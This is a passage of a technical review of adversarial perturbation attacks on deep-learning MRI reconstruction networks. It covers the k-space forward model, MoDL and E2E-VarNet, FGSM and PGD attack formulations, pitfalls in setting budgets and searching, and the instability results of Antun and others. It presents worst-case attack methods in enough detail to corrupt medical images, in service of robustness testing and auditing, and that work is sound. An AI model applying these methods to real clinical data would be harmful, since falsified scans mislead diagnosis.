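# Adversarial attacks on deep learning MRI reconstruction and defences that need no retraining

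## How undersampled MRI data become an image

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) produces cross-sectional pictures of the inside of the body without ionising radiation. The scanner records radio signals, and a computer turns them into a picture, a step called reconstruction. A full recording is slow, so scanners often record only part of the signal and software fills in the rest. On the usual benchmarks, neural networks now do this better than earlier mathematical methods. However, a very small, deliberately chosen change to the recorded data can make a network produce a badly wrong picture. Engineers can train networks to resist such changes, but retraining takes a lot of computation and tends to make ordinary images somewhat worse. Researchers are therefore interested in the harder problem of protecting a trained network without retraining it.

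### What the scanner records

A receiver coil placed close to the knee or head acts as an antenna and picks up the signal. Each sample measures one spatial frequency of the image. Low frequencies hold overall brightness and broad shapes, while high frequencies hold edges and fine texture. The grid of samples is called k-space. If the scanner fills the whole grid, an inverse Fourier transform is enough to recover the image.

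An ordinary two-dimensional scan fills k-space one line after another, and each line takes time. Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues (2018) note in *fastMRI* that acquisition can easily exceed 30 minutes, which raises costs, is hard on patients and gives them more time to move and blur the image. Skipping lines shortens the scan. The lines that the scanner does acquire form the sampling pattern, Ω. The acceleration rate, R, is the factor by which the number of lines is reduced, so at R = 4 the scanner acquires about a quarter of them.

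Filling the skipped lines with zeros and applying the inverse transform produces the zero-filled image. It shows recognisable anatomy overlaid with aliasing. If the gaps are evenly spaced, the aliasing appears as displaced copies of the body that overlap the true one.

Most modern scanners have several coils, each most sensitive to the tissue nearest to it. A sensitivity map S<sub>i</sub> describes how strongly coil i responds at each point. Coil i therefore records the Fourier transform of the product of S<sub>i</sub> and the image. To estimate these maps, scanners usually acquire a block of adjacent lines at the centre of k-space, called the calibration lines (ACS, for auto-calibration signal). Under the fastMRI masks, these make up 8% of all lines at R = 4 and 4% at R = 8.

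The central lines also make the true acceleration somewhat lower than the nominal rate in some experiments. One sampling pattern in *End-to-End Variational Networks for Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (Sriram, Zbontar and colleagues, 2020) keeps 30 central lines plus every fourth line of the remainder. On a grid of 320 lines, it keeps about 102, so the true acceleration is about 3 rather than the nominal 4.

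All of this fits into one equation, the forward model:

$$y_\Omega = E_\Omega x + n$$

Here x is the image, n is measurement noise and y<sub>Ω</sub> is the acquired data from all coils. The forward operator E<sub>Ω</sub> multiplies the image by each sensitivity map, takes the Fourier transform and keeps only the lines in Ω. Its adjoint E<sub>Ω</sub><sup>H</sup> fills the missing lines with zeros, takes the inverse Fourier transform and combines the coil images into one. The zero-filled image is therefore z<sub>Ω</sub> = E<sub>Ω</sub><sup>H</sup>y<sub>Ω</sub>.

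### What the skipped lines leave open

With a single coil, the equation has fewer measurements than unknowns. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) models MRI this way, with a subsampled Fourier transform as the measurement matrix. Adding a pattern whose spatial frequencies all lie on skipped lines changes the image but not the measurements. These patterns form the kernel, or null space, of the forward operator. At R = 4 the kernel has three quarters of the dimensions of the image space, so infinitely many images fit any given set of measurements exactly. The zero-filled image is the one whose kernel component is zero.

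Using several coils adds measurements that help determine the image. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026) states that there are always fewer measurements than unknowns, while *Training-Free Adversarial Robustness in Computational MRI* (Saberi, Zhang and Akçakaya, 2025) has more measurements than unknowns. The second description is correct for multi-coil scans, at least as a count, because 15 coils at R = 4 give 3.75 samples per pixel. But the coils' views overlap, so many of those samples are nearly redundant. Some image changes therefore affect the data so little that noise can hide them, and inverting the equation amplifies the noise. This reduces a theoretical 15-fold speed-up to the clinical acceleration factors of two to three that Zbontar and colleagues report for parallel imaging. The exact kernel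 is thus a feature of the single-coil case, but a multi-coil scan still has directions that are almost as badly determined.

Knowledge of what bodies look like narrows the choice of image. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, define the feasible set of a measurement as all the realistic images that could have produced it, given some admissible amount of noise. If that set contains one image with a small lesion and another without it, no reconstruction method can determine from the data alone whether the lesion is there. On their account, the measurement itself can therefore lead to a hallucination (a plausible feature that is absent from the patient, or the loss of a real one), even if the particular network has no flaw.

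### Filling the gap

Parallel imaging uses data from multiple coils to make up for the missing samples. SENSE inverts the forward model directly, using the coil sensitivity maps. GRAPPA works in k-space and computes each missing sample as a weighted combination of neighbouring acquired samples from all coils, with weights estimated from the calibration lines. Neither method makes assumptions about anatomy, and both have the noise problem just described.

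Compressed sensing adds an assumption: real images are sparse, meaning that a suitable transform leaves most of their values near zero. The software looks for an image that fits the data and is also sparse:

$$\min_x \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|E_\Omega x - y_\Omega\|_2^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

The penalty function R(x), which is unrelated to the acceleration rate, is usually either the sum of the absolute wavelet coefficients or total variation. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours flat regions with sharp borders. The weight λ sets how much sparsity counts relative to fit. If λ is too high, fine texture tends to disappear, as Zbontar and colleagues saw in their total-variation baseline.

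Learned reconstruction replaces the hand-written penalty with a neural network fitted to examples. In the simplest version, the network takes the zero-filled image as input and outputs the finished image. The standard architecture for this is the U-Net, which shrinks the image through a series of convolutional layers and then enlarges it again, with direct links between layers of equal resolution. In the fastMRI baseline, training minimises the average absolute difference between the output and the fully sampled image. The design has no step that compares the output with the measurements, and the multi-coil baseline does not use the sensitivity maps.

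Aggarwal, Mani and Jacob (2017), in *MoDL*, argue that direct inversion cannot guarantee agreement with the measured data. They say it also needs a large network, because aliasing can carry signal from one side of the image to the other. They instead build an unrolled network by taking an iterative algorithm like those used in compressed sensing, fixing the number of iterations and replacing the sparsity penalty with a small network. MoDL has 113,929 trainable parameters, compared with 214 million in the largest fastMRI U-Net.

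### One step of MoDL

Each step begins with an image x<sub>k</sub>. A five-layer convolutional network estimates the noise and aliasing in it and subtracts them, which gives a denoised image d<sub>k</sub>. The denoiser has no access to the measurements, so d<sub>k</sub> may have drifted away from them. The second half of the step, data consistency, pulls it back by solving a least-squares problem:

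$$x_{k+1} = \arg\min_x \; \|E_\Omega x - y_\Omega\|_2^2 + \lambda\|x - d_k\|_2^2$$

The first term penalises disagreement with the acquired data and the second penalises departure from the denoised image. Training sets the balance λ along with the network's weights. The problem has an explicit solution:

$$x_{k+1} = (E_\Omega^H E_\Omega + \lambda I)^{-1}(z_\Omega + \lambda d_k)$$

The zero-filled image z<sub>Ω</sub> appears in this formula, so any error in it enters the computation at every step, not only at the start.

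With one coil, the solution can be computed separately for each k-space sample. At an acquired location, the new value is (y + λd)/(1 + λ), a weighted average of the measured value y and the denoiser's value d. At a skipped location, the new value is d. For example, with λ = 0.1 and a denoised value of 12, an acquired sample measured at 10 becomes 10.18, while a skipped sample stays at 12. Data consistency therefore keeps acquired samples close to their measured values but, with a single coil, does not constrain the skipped ones.

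With several coils, the frequencies can no longer be solved for separately, because the coils' sensitivity maps mix neighbouring frequencies. Aggarwal and colleagues then use conjugate gradients, an iterative method for solving linear systems without computing the inverse. The acquired data now constrain the skipped lines too, but only to the extent that the sensitivity maps differ between coils.

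MoDL repeats the step ten times with the same weights. Training compares only the last image with the fully sampled reference and adjusts all the steps together. In the original experiments, which used brain scans from four volunteers for training and a fifth for testing, image quality levelled off after about eight to ten steps. Saberi and colleagues mainly attack and defend a modified MoDL, also with ten steps.

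E2E-VarNet, the network of Sriram and colleagues, has the same overall structure as MoDL but works on k-space rather than on the image. It takes a single corrective step towards the measured values instead of solving the least-squares problem. Its 12 stages each contain a U-Net, with about 30 million parameters in total, and another small network estimates the sensitivity maps from the calibration lines. Most of its advantage over the earlier VarNet comes from the larger networks. On knee scans at R = 8 with random sampling, switching to U-Nets raised structural similarity (a score explained below) from 0.762 to 0.870, while learning the sensitivity maps added 0.007 to the score of a version that already worked in k-space.

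### Test data and image scores

Testing these networks almost always requires scans whose correct image is known. The fastMRI dataset, from Facebook AI Research and the NYU School of Medicine, contains fully sampled raw k-space data from 1,594 knee scans and 6,970 brain scans. Researchers delete some of the k-space lines, reconstruct an image from the rest and compare it with the image from the complete data. This is convenient but slightly artificial because, as Zbontar and colleagues acknowledge, deleting lines after the scan leaves out physical effects that depend on the sampling pattern. Newer raw-data collections cover other anatomy, such as *MosaicMRI* (2026) for the musculoskeletal system, but both Saberi and colleagues and Buğday and colleagues test on fastMRI knees and brains.

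Normalised mean squared error (NMSE) divides the summed squared error by the summed squared intensity of the reference, so 0 is perfect. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the mean squared error (MSE) on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\max(v)^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

where max(v) is the highest intensity in the reference. If the MSE grows tenfold, the fraction shrinks tenfold, its logarithm falls by 1 and the PSNR falls by 10 dB. A fall of 20 dB means a hundred times the error. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images, 7 × 7 pixels in fastMRI, by their average brightness, their contrast and how closely their patterns vary together. Identical images score 1.

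Zbontar and colleagues and Sriram and colleagues give these results for the multi-coil knee test set:

| Method | R | NMSE | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 4 | 0.0503 | 30.88 | 0.628 |
| U-Net | 4 | 0.0106 | 35.91 | 0.904 |
| E2E-VarNet | 4 | 0.005 | 40 | 0.930 |
| Total variation | 8 | 0.0760 | 28.25 | 0.593 |
| U-Net | 8 | 0.0171 | 33.57 | 0.858 |
| E2E-VarNet | 8 | 0.009 | 37 | 0.890 |

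At R = 4, E2E-VarNet scores about 9 dB higher than total variation, whose mean squared error is roughly eight times as large. This gap on undisturbed data helps explain why the field moved to networks.

However, an image can score highly and still have some details wrong. For example, a slice of 320 × 320 pixels that is perfect except for one false 10 × 10 pixel spot, whose brightness is off by a fifth of the maximum, would have a PSNR of about 44 dB, better than any average in the table. At the fastMRI knee resolution, that spot measures 5 mm by 5 mm, large enough to matter to a radiologist. Iagaru and colleagues make the same criticism of root mean squared error and SSIM, and Sriram and colleagues call their own scores only a rough estimate of quality.

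### Adversarial perturbations and training-free defences

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a network's input, chosen to cause either the largest possible error in the output or a particular error. In MRI, the change is made to the k-space data or the zero-filled image, and an optimisation procedure usually finds it by following the network's gradients. A perturbation budget ε limits its size so that a person comparing the two inputs would see no difference. Random noise of the same size usually causes far less error because it isn't chosen for its effect. The perturbation does not have to resemble anything that happens in a scanner. Its main use is to show how badly a network can perform within a stated distance of a normal input.

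Here, a defence is training-free if it acts during reconstruction and leaves the reconstruction network's weights unchanged. Compressing the input as a JPEG, smoothing it by total variation and averaging over randomly perturbed copies all qualify when applied to an already trained network. So does the method of Saberi and colleagues, which searches near the suspect input for one whose reconstruction passes a consistency check. Adversarial training does not qualify, because it adds perturbed examples to the training set. Cleaning the input with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, is a borderline case because it can leave the reconstruction network unchanged, but someone has to train the generator first. A training-free method may also move computing time from training to every scan.

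## Constructing a worst-case perturbation

Before searching for a worst-case perturbation, the tester has to decide what the attacker knows, where the perturbation enters the data, how large it may be and what counts as damage. These choices strongly affect how damaging a perturbation the search finds.

### The attacker's knowledge

Most tests assume a white-box attacker, who has the network's weights, the undersampled data and the forward operator. This attacker can use backpropagation to compute how the output error depends on each input value. An attacker without the weights can try a transfer attack, which means building the perturbation on a substitute network and hoping it also works on the real one. Transfer attacks are usually weaker. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier of small colour photographs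 to resist perturbations. Its accuracy was 46% against a white-box attacker and 64% against transfer attacks.

A tester looking for the worst case gives the attacker full access to the system. If the system includes a defence, that access should cover it too, which makes the attack adaptive.

### Image or k-space

The perturbation can be added to the true image, the k-space data or the zero-filled image. In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) mostly add it to the true image and then simulate the scan. They look for a small change to the image that causes a large change in the network's output. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) object in *On Instabilities of Conventional Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction to Small Adversarial Perturbations* that a real attacker has no fully sampled image and has only an estimate of the multi-coil forward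 operator. They instead perturb the zero-filled image, which anyone with the undersampled data can compute. Saberi and colleagues do the same in their main experiments.

Raj, Bresler and Li (2020), in *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, argue for perturbing the measurements, using an example in which an image has two unknowns. The scanner records the first at full strength and the second at a tenth of its strength, so the reconstruction multiplies the second measurement by 10. A change of ε to the second unknown becomes 0.1ε in the measurement and ε again in the reconstruction, but a change of ε to the second measurement becomes an error of 10ε. The example extends to the zero-filled image. The adjoint shrinks the second measurement by another factor of ten, so a change of ε to the second entry of the zero-filled image becomes an error of 100ε. A perturbation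 budget therefore means little unless the tester states whether it applies to the original image, the measurements or the zero-filled image.

Raj and colleagues give two further reasons. Some changes to the measurements don't correspond to any change in the image, and an error in the assumed forward operator can produce such changes. Both points apply to multi-coil MRI, where noise in one coil may be inconsistent with what the other coils record. They matter less for a single coil with a plain subsampled Fourier transform, because any change to the acquired samples corresponds to a complex-valued image change with the same Euclidean norm.

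### Norms and budgets

The maximum norm of a perturbation is its largest change to any single value. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The maximum norm suits images because all pixels share one intensity scale, so a per-pixel cap has a direct visual meaning. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that 8-bit images discard anything below 1/255 of the intensity range, so a classifier should ignore smaller changes. Zhang and colleagues set ε to 1/255 of the zero-filled image's peak. Saberi and colleagues mostly use 0.01 on images scaled from 0 to 1, about two and a half times as much.

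In k-space, samples near the centre are far stronger than those at the edges. If a central sample measures 1,000 and an edge sample measures 1, a cap of 1 on the change to any sample allows a 0.1% change in the first and a 100% change in the second. Zhang and colleagues avoid k-space budgets for this reason. The usual solution is to budget the Euclidean norm of the whole perturbation as a fraction of the signal's norm. For their k-space test, Saberi and colleagues allow 5% of the norm of the acquired data. *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations* (Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues, 2022) sets a separate budget for each coil, from 0 to 2.5% of that coil's signal, because the coils differ in sensitivity. With one budget for all coils, the search could put nearly all of the perturbation into a coil with a weak signal.

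Buğday and colleagues are an exception because they apply a maximum-norm budget of 10<sup>−6</sup> in k-space. That budget is hard to interpret without the scale of the data, but they also compare the zero-filled images before and after the perturbation. The average PSNR is at least 50 dB and the normalised root mean squared error at most 0.02, so the perturbation changes these images by roughly 1–2%, similar to the upper part of the range in Morshuis and colleagues.

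A maximum-norm budget of "1%" can allow a larger disturbance than a Euclidean budget of 2.5%. On a 320 × 320 image, a change of 0.01 at every pixel has a Euclidean norm of 0.01 × 320 = 3.2. If the root-mean-square intensity of the image is 0.2, its own norm is 0.2 × 320 = 64, so the change amounts to 5% of that.

### What counts as damage

In the notation of Saberi and colleagues, the attack solves

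$$\max_{\|r\|_p \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(z_\Omega + r,\, E_\Omega;\, \theta),\; f(z_\Omega,\, E_\Omega;\, \theta)\big)$$

Here f is the reconstruction network with weights θ, r is the perturbation, and p selects the norm (∞ for the maximum norm, 2 for the Euclidean). The loss 𝓛, usually the mean squared error, compares the perturbed reconstruction with the network's own clean reconstruction, so the attack needs no fully sampled reference. Saberi and colleagues treat this as the realistic case because a patient's undersampled scan comes with no reference.

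A tester working with fastMRI has the reference image and can use it in place of the clean reconstruction. The attack then maximises the distance from the true image rather than the change in the output. These can differ, because a perturbation might move a poor reconstruction closer to the true image.

Without the reference, the search cannot start from zero perturbation. The two reconstructions are identical there, so the squared error and its gradient are both 0, and the search has no direction to follow. It has to start from a small random perturbation instead. *On Instabilities of Unsupervised Denoising Diffusion Models in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Reconstruction* (Han et al., 2024) uses one with 1/10,000 of the norm of the k-space data.

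The formula above counts error anywhere in the image. Morshuis and colleagues multiply the error by a mask so that only a chosen region counts. Buğday and colleagues instead try to make a specific false feature appear. They draw a short white line on the clean reconstruction and minimise the sum of two averages: the squared distance to this target image inside the line's region, and the squared distance to the clean reconstruction everywhere else. This needs no reference either, and any shape the tester can draw could replace the line.

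### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The tester runs the network once, backpropagates the loss to the input and changes every input value by the full budget, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

$$r = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_z \mathcal{L})$$

The size of each gradient value doesn't affect the perturbation. A maximum-norm budget limits the change to each pixel separately, so the attack can change every pixel by the full amount.

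This would be exact if the loss were linear in the input. In a real network the gradient changes along the way, so a direction that was right at the start may be wrong by the end. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss here, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

1. Choose a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Add it to the input, run the network and compute the loss.
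3. Backpropagate to find the gradient for every input value.
4. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
5. Cut any change larger than ε back to ε, then return to step 2.

Cutting the changes back is the projection, written Π<sub>ε</sub>, so one round is

$$r_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(r_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_r \mathcal{L})\big)$$

Saberi and colleagues use ε = 0.01 and α = 0.002 when generating examples for adversarial training. With these values, if a pixel's change starts at 0.005 and its gradient stays positive, the change grows to 0.007, 0.009 and then 0.011, which the projection cuts to 0.010. If the gradient later turns negative because other pixels have changed, the next step reduces the change to 0.008, a correction that FGSM cannot make because it takes only one step.

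With a Euclidean budget, both the step and the projection change. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the general rule, which is to step in the steepest direction for the chosen norm and then project back into the budget. For the Euclidean norm, the steepest direction is the gradient divided by its length. The projection multiplies every value in the perturbation by the same factor, which is 0.8 if the perturbation's norm is 1.25 times the budget. The inputs with the largest gradients therefore receive most of the change.

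Some testers modify the search itself. Han et al. use Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each value, and *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) notes that Adam often finds adversarial examples faster than ordinary gradient descent. Buğday and colleagues step against the gradient because they are minimising a distance to a target, and they keep the best perturbation found so far in case the last one is worse. The MRI tests combine all these choices differently:

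| Test | Perturbed data | Budget | Search | Output compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Zero-filled image | Maximum norm, 1/255 of peak | FGSM | Clean reconstruction |
| Saberi and colleagues, main test | Zero-filled image | Maximum norm, 0.01 | PGD | Clean reconstruction |
| Saberi and colleagues, k-space test | k-space | Euclidean, 5% | PGD, 5 steps | Clean reconstruction |
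| Morshuis and colleagues | k-space | Euclidean, up to 2.5% per coil | PGD, 10 steps | Fully sampled image |
| Buğday and colleagues | k-space, real part only | Maximum norm, 10<sup>−6</sup> | Signed steps, 150 | Target with a drawn line |

### Why a tiny change can be enough

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model. Suppose one output pixel is a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and the budget allows a change of 0.01 per input. The worst perturbation raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one, so all the contributions add up:

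$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1$$

On a scale from 0 to 1, the pixel goes from black to white. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel. Their average is 0 and their typical size grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

$$\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.01$$

The random perturbation has the same maximum norm and Euclidean norm as the worst one, but a hundredth of the effect. With only 100 inputs, the worst perturbation would have 10 times the effect of the random one rather than 100 times, so larger images are more vulnerable. Even half of the worst-case shift is 50 standard deviations from the average shift that random signs produce, so in this model a random perturbation would practically never reach it.

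A reconstruction network has many output pixels, each with its own pattern of weights, and one perturbation can't match all the patterns. The example therefore shows how much a single pixel's value can change, which doesn't establish how much the entire image can change.

### Turning an image perturbation into a k-space one

An attack on the zero-filled image changes something that the scanner never records. If it is to represent a disturbance of the measurements, there must be a k-space change w, confined to the acquired lines, whose zero-filled image is r. For multi-coil data, Saberi and colleagues compute it as

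$$w = E_\Omega\,(E_\Omega^H E_\Omega)^{-1}\, r$$

The calculation first finds an image u that satisfies E<sub>Ω</sub><sup>H</sup>E<sub>Ω</sub>u = r, then simulates the scan of u to get w. Because E<sub>Ω</sub> outputs only acquired lines, w is zero on the skipped ones. Applying the adjoint to w gives exactly r, so feeding MoDL the input z<sub>Ω</sub> + r is the same as feeding it the zero-filled image of y<sub>Ω</sub> + w. Simulating the scan of r directly would not work, because the zero-filled image would be E<sub>Ω</sub><sup>H</sup>E<sub>Ω</sub>r instead of r.

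Since a multi-coil scan has more samples than pixels, infinitely many k-space changes produce the same r. The formula gives the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. Zhang and colleagues used this change to pass an image-domain perturbation to GRAPPA, which works on k-space.

The conversion requires E<sub>Ω</sub><sup>H</sup>E<sub>Ω</sub> to be invertible, which it is not with a single coil. A typical r then contains frequencies that lie on skipped lines, so no acquired data could produce it. Even with several coils, the inverse amplifies the parts of r that the coils determine poorly. In the two-unknown example, a change of ε in the zero-filled image corresponds to a change of 10ε in the measurements. Saberi and colleagues present the conversion as evidence that image-domain attacks fit the physics of the scan. The converted change does fall on the acquired measurements, but it may not be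 small there. A tester can check this by reporting the norm of w as a fraction of the norm of y<sub>Ω</sub>.

### How the test goes wrong

Any perturbation found by these methods proves that the network can fail at least that badly, but a search that finds none doesn't prove the network is robust, because the search may have been poor. Saberi and colleagues' brain-scan results show the weakness of one-step attacks. A network retrained for robustness by a method called SMUG scored 36.24 dB under FGSM but 29.67 dB under PGD, a drop equivalent to multiplying the mean squared error by about 4.5. It tied with their own defence under FGSM but fell almost 7 dB behind it under PGD.

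Step size matters as well as the number of steps. Ten steps of ε/5 are just enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. Saberi and colleagues take five steps of ε/5 in their k-space test, so a search that starts near zero reaches the edge of the budget only if all five steps point the same way. Their test may therefore understate the damage. A simple check is to run the attack for much longer and see whether the loss still rises, as *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) does for image classifiers by comparing 100 steps with 1,000.

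A search from a single starting point can get stuck at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found very similar final losses, which suggests that one run is often enough. But they attacked classifiers of small images, and they acknowledge that rare, much worse points could exist. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that most attacks benefit from random restarts, especially against models trained for robustness. Comparing an ordinary network with a retrained one from a single start could therefore make the retrained one look more robust than it is.

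A result is also hard to interpret unless the paper states the norm used for the perturbation budget, where it applies, how the data are scaled and whether coils share the budget. Pseudocode isn't always a reliable guide to these details. In Han et al.'s pseudocode, the check for an oversized perturbation uses its absolute norm, but the rescaling that follows uses a fraction of the k-space norm. Buğday and colleagues include a step that clips the real part of k-space to between 0 and 1, which would erase every negative value. Their zero-filled images hardly changed, so the code they ran probably didn't do this.

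If the budget is so large that the change is visible, the test no longer measures sensitivity to small disturbances. Aliasing in the zero-filled image can hide a change, so a stricter check is to add the perturbation to the fully sampled data and inspect that image, as Zhang and colleagues and Morshuis and colleagues do. Morshuis and colleagues also measured the background noise in their scans and found it similar in scale to their perturbations. A single budget shows the error at only one perturbation size. Raj and colleagues average the largest error found for each test image and repeat this at several budgets, including budgets not used in training.

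Finally, the search may produce a perturbation that no scanner could. The clearest example is a change to k-space lines that the scanner skipped. The search can also be too restricted. Buğday and colleagues alter only the real part of k-space, though scanner noise also affects the imaginary part. This was enough for their purpose, but searching over both parts could find a more damaging perturbation. Morshuis and colleagues also test a disturbance that plainly can occur, a slight rotation of the patient. Because they have only one angle to choose, they need no gradients and try every angle between −5° and 5° in steps of 0.1°.

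### Who could do this, and why test for it

To attack a real scan, someone would need to change the raw data after the coils record them and before the network processes them. On a commercial scanner, both steps usually take place inside the manufacturer's closed software, and Saberi and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely. The attacker would also need the network, or a good imitation of it, and enough time to compute a perturbation for that scan. Stored data are easier to reach. Buğday and colleagues consider a case where an adversary has contaminated part of a k-space dataset and the defender must work out which scans to trust.

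Most testers use attacks mainly to search for worst-case errors, rather than to guard against sabotage. Morshuis and colleagues think that auditing a medical system includes knowing the maximum harm an algorithm can do, and Antun and colleagues offer their test to regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration. Patient movement, faulty equipment and ordinary noise all disturb real scans, and Antun and colleagues argue that the combined effect can be too specific to model in advance.

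A worst-case search can't show how often such a disturbance comes close to a bad perturbation. Antun and colleagues accept that the resulting artefacts might be rare, but say that showing this would take large statistical tests.

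## What the instability results show and why instability arises

Antun and colleagues supplied the founding evidence that reconstruction networks are unstable, in a study posted in February 2019 and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2020. They tested six existing networks, four for MRI and two for computed tomography (CT), which reconstructs an image from X-ray projections. They chose networks that had strong published results and differed in architecture, training images and the amount of data sampled.

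### Six networks and three tests

The test for tiny perturbations searches for a change r to the true image x that has a large effect on the output. Instead of a fixed budget, it uses a penalty on the size of r:

$$\max_r \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|f(E_\Omega(x + r)) - p\|_2^2 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|r\|_2^2$$

Here f is the network as a function of the measurements, and p is either the true image or the network's clean reconstruction. A larger λ keeps the perturbation r smaller, as does stopping the search early. Antun and colleagues used early stopping to show that one network's output got steadily worse as the perturbation grew. For the network AUTOMAP, the artefacts looked very different depending on which image they used as p.

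The test for small structural changes involves no search. Antun and colleagues added a clearly visible detail to the image, such as a playing-card symbol or a line of text, and checked whether it remained visible after reconstruction. The detail stands in for something like a small tumour. In the sampling test, they gave a trained network more or less data than it had in training and plotted the PSNR. Users would expect more data to give a better image. Philips scanners with compressed sensing already let the operator change the undersampling for every scan.

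| Network | Data | Sampled | Tiny perturbation | Small detail | More data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | Brain MRI, one coil | 60% | Severe artefacts | Kept | Network can't accept it |
| Deep MRI | Heart MRI, one coil | 33% | Severe artefacts | Kept | Better image |
| MRI-VN | Knee MRI, 15 coils | 15% | Severe artefacts | Partly lost | No gain |
| DAGAN | Brain MRI, one coil | 20% | No failure reported | Badly blurred | Worse image |
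| Med 50 | CT, patient images | 50 lines | Moderately unstable | No failure reported | Worse image |
| Ell 50 | CT, drawn ellipses | 50 lines | No failure reported | Lost entirely | Much worse image |

Every network failed at least one test, but in different ways. Deep MRI preserved symbols and letters absent from its training set, even when Antun and colleagues reduced its sampling to 25%. Yet a perturbation too small to see produced artefacts in its reconstruction that looked like real anatomy. AUTOMAP's developers had added white noise to its training measurements, but it still failed under perturbations that looked like white noise. As the perturbations grew, a heart symbol in the brain image faded and then disappeared. Antun and colleagues noticed that networks that were very stable in one of these two tests tended to be very unstable in the other.

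Some networks got worse with extra data because a network learns to remove the aliasing that one sampling pattern produces, and sampling extra lines changes the aliasing. Antun and colleagues conclude that engineers would have to retrain for every pattern, sampling rate and image size, which might mean hundreds of networks. Their own results don't fully support this, because Deep MRI improved with more data. Deep MRI and MRI-VN, the two networks that didn't get worse, are both unrolled networks with data-consistency steps. Those steps may have helped them handle extra data, but didn't protect either network from tiny perturbations.

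Antun and colleagues ran compressed-sensing methods on the same data to check that the networks were at fault and not the reconstruction problem. They saw little change, but Zhang and colleagues later challenged the comparison. The main weakness of Antun and colleagues' study is that its evidence for the first two tests consists of individual images, which show that the failures occur but not how often. They also say that six networks are too few to establish that every architecture is unstable. Only one of the six used several coils, as most modern scanners do.

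### Tests on newer networks

Jia, Hong and colleagues (2022) tested MoDL on 15-coil fastMRI knee scans in *On the Robustness of deep learning-based MRI Reconstruction to image transformations*. Their perturbation changed each value in the zero-filled image by at most 0.03/255, or about 0.0001. This limit is nominally 85 times smaller than the main one used by Saberi and colleagues, although the comparison depends on how each group scaled its images. Jia, Hong and colleagues also tested larger changes that needed no search, such as turning the zero-filled image upside down, blanking out a patch of it, or replacing a patch with part of another image.

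| Input to MoDL | NMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.0013 | 0.944 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.4952 | 0.439 |
| Spatial transformation | 0.6824 | 0.758 |

The adversarial perturbation multiplied MoDL's squared error by about 380, which lowered PSNR by 26 dB. Antun and colleagues had already found severe artefacts in another multi-coil unrolled network, MRI-VN. The MoDL result includes error scores as well as example images.

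The transformation result is harder to interpret. Jia and colleagues call the transformations tiny, but the rotation was 180°, and they give one combined score for transformed inputs. They also transformed the zero-filled image after the simulated scan. If a patient turned over in a scanner, the coils would stay where they were, so the zero-filled image would be E<sub>Ω</sub><sup>H</sup>E<sub>Ω</sub>T(x), where T is the rotation. Jia and colleagues instead gave the network T(E<sub>Ω</sub><sup>H</sup>E<sub>Ω</sub>x), which is generally a different image. Their formula doesn't include rotating the sensitivity maps as well, and without that step MoDL's data-consistency steps use a forward operator that doesn't match the input. Blanking out a patch has a similar problem, because missing tissue in a real scan would also change the aliasing elsewhere in the image. The large error therefore shows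 that MoDL is sensitive to a mismatch between its input and the assumed physics. It is weak evidence about patients who lie at a slight angle, and the ±5° search by Morshuis and colleagues is a better test of that.

Tests since 2020 cover most of the main types of network. Morshuis and colleagues attacked the U-Net and E2E-VarNet in 2022, Han et al. attacked diffusion models in 2024, and Saberi and colleagues attacked a modified MoDL in 2025. In 2026 Buğday and colleagues attacked the U-Net and E2E-VarNet with the same budget, and neither was more stable in both tests. On brain scans, the average SSIM between the clean and perturbed reconstructions was 0.68 for the U-Net and 0.98 for E2E-VarNet. On multi-coil knee scans, E2E-VarNet had the larger normalised root mean squared error, 0.42 against 0.23 for the U-Net.

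Buğday and colleagues cite one earlier study that, contrary to their own results, found networks resilient to adversarial perturbations, and they say researchers have not agreed on how networks compare with classical methods. Still, failures have now appeared in several architectures, in both single-coil and multi-coil data, and in the work of research groups using different attack code, so a bug or an odd choice of network can no longer plausibly explain them all.

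### Why accurate reconstruction can require instability

Gottschling and colleagues trace instability to the kernel of the forward operator, the set of image changes that leave the measurements unchanged. Their theory, first posted in January 2020 and published in final form in *SIAM Review* in 2025, covers any reconstruction method, with or without a neural network.

The central argument needs only two images, x and x′, with measurements y = E<sub>Ω</sub>x and y′ = E<sub>Ω</sub>x′. Suppose a method f recovers each image with an error of at most η:

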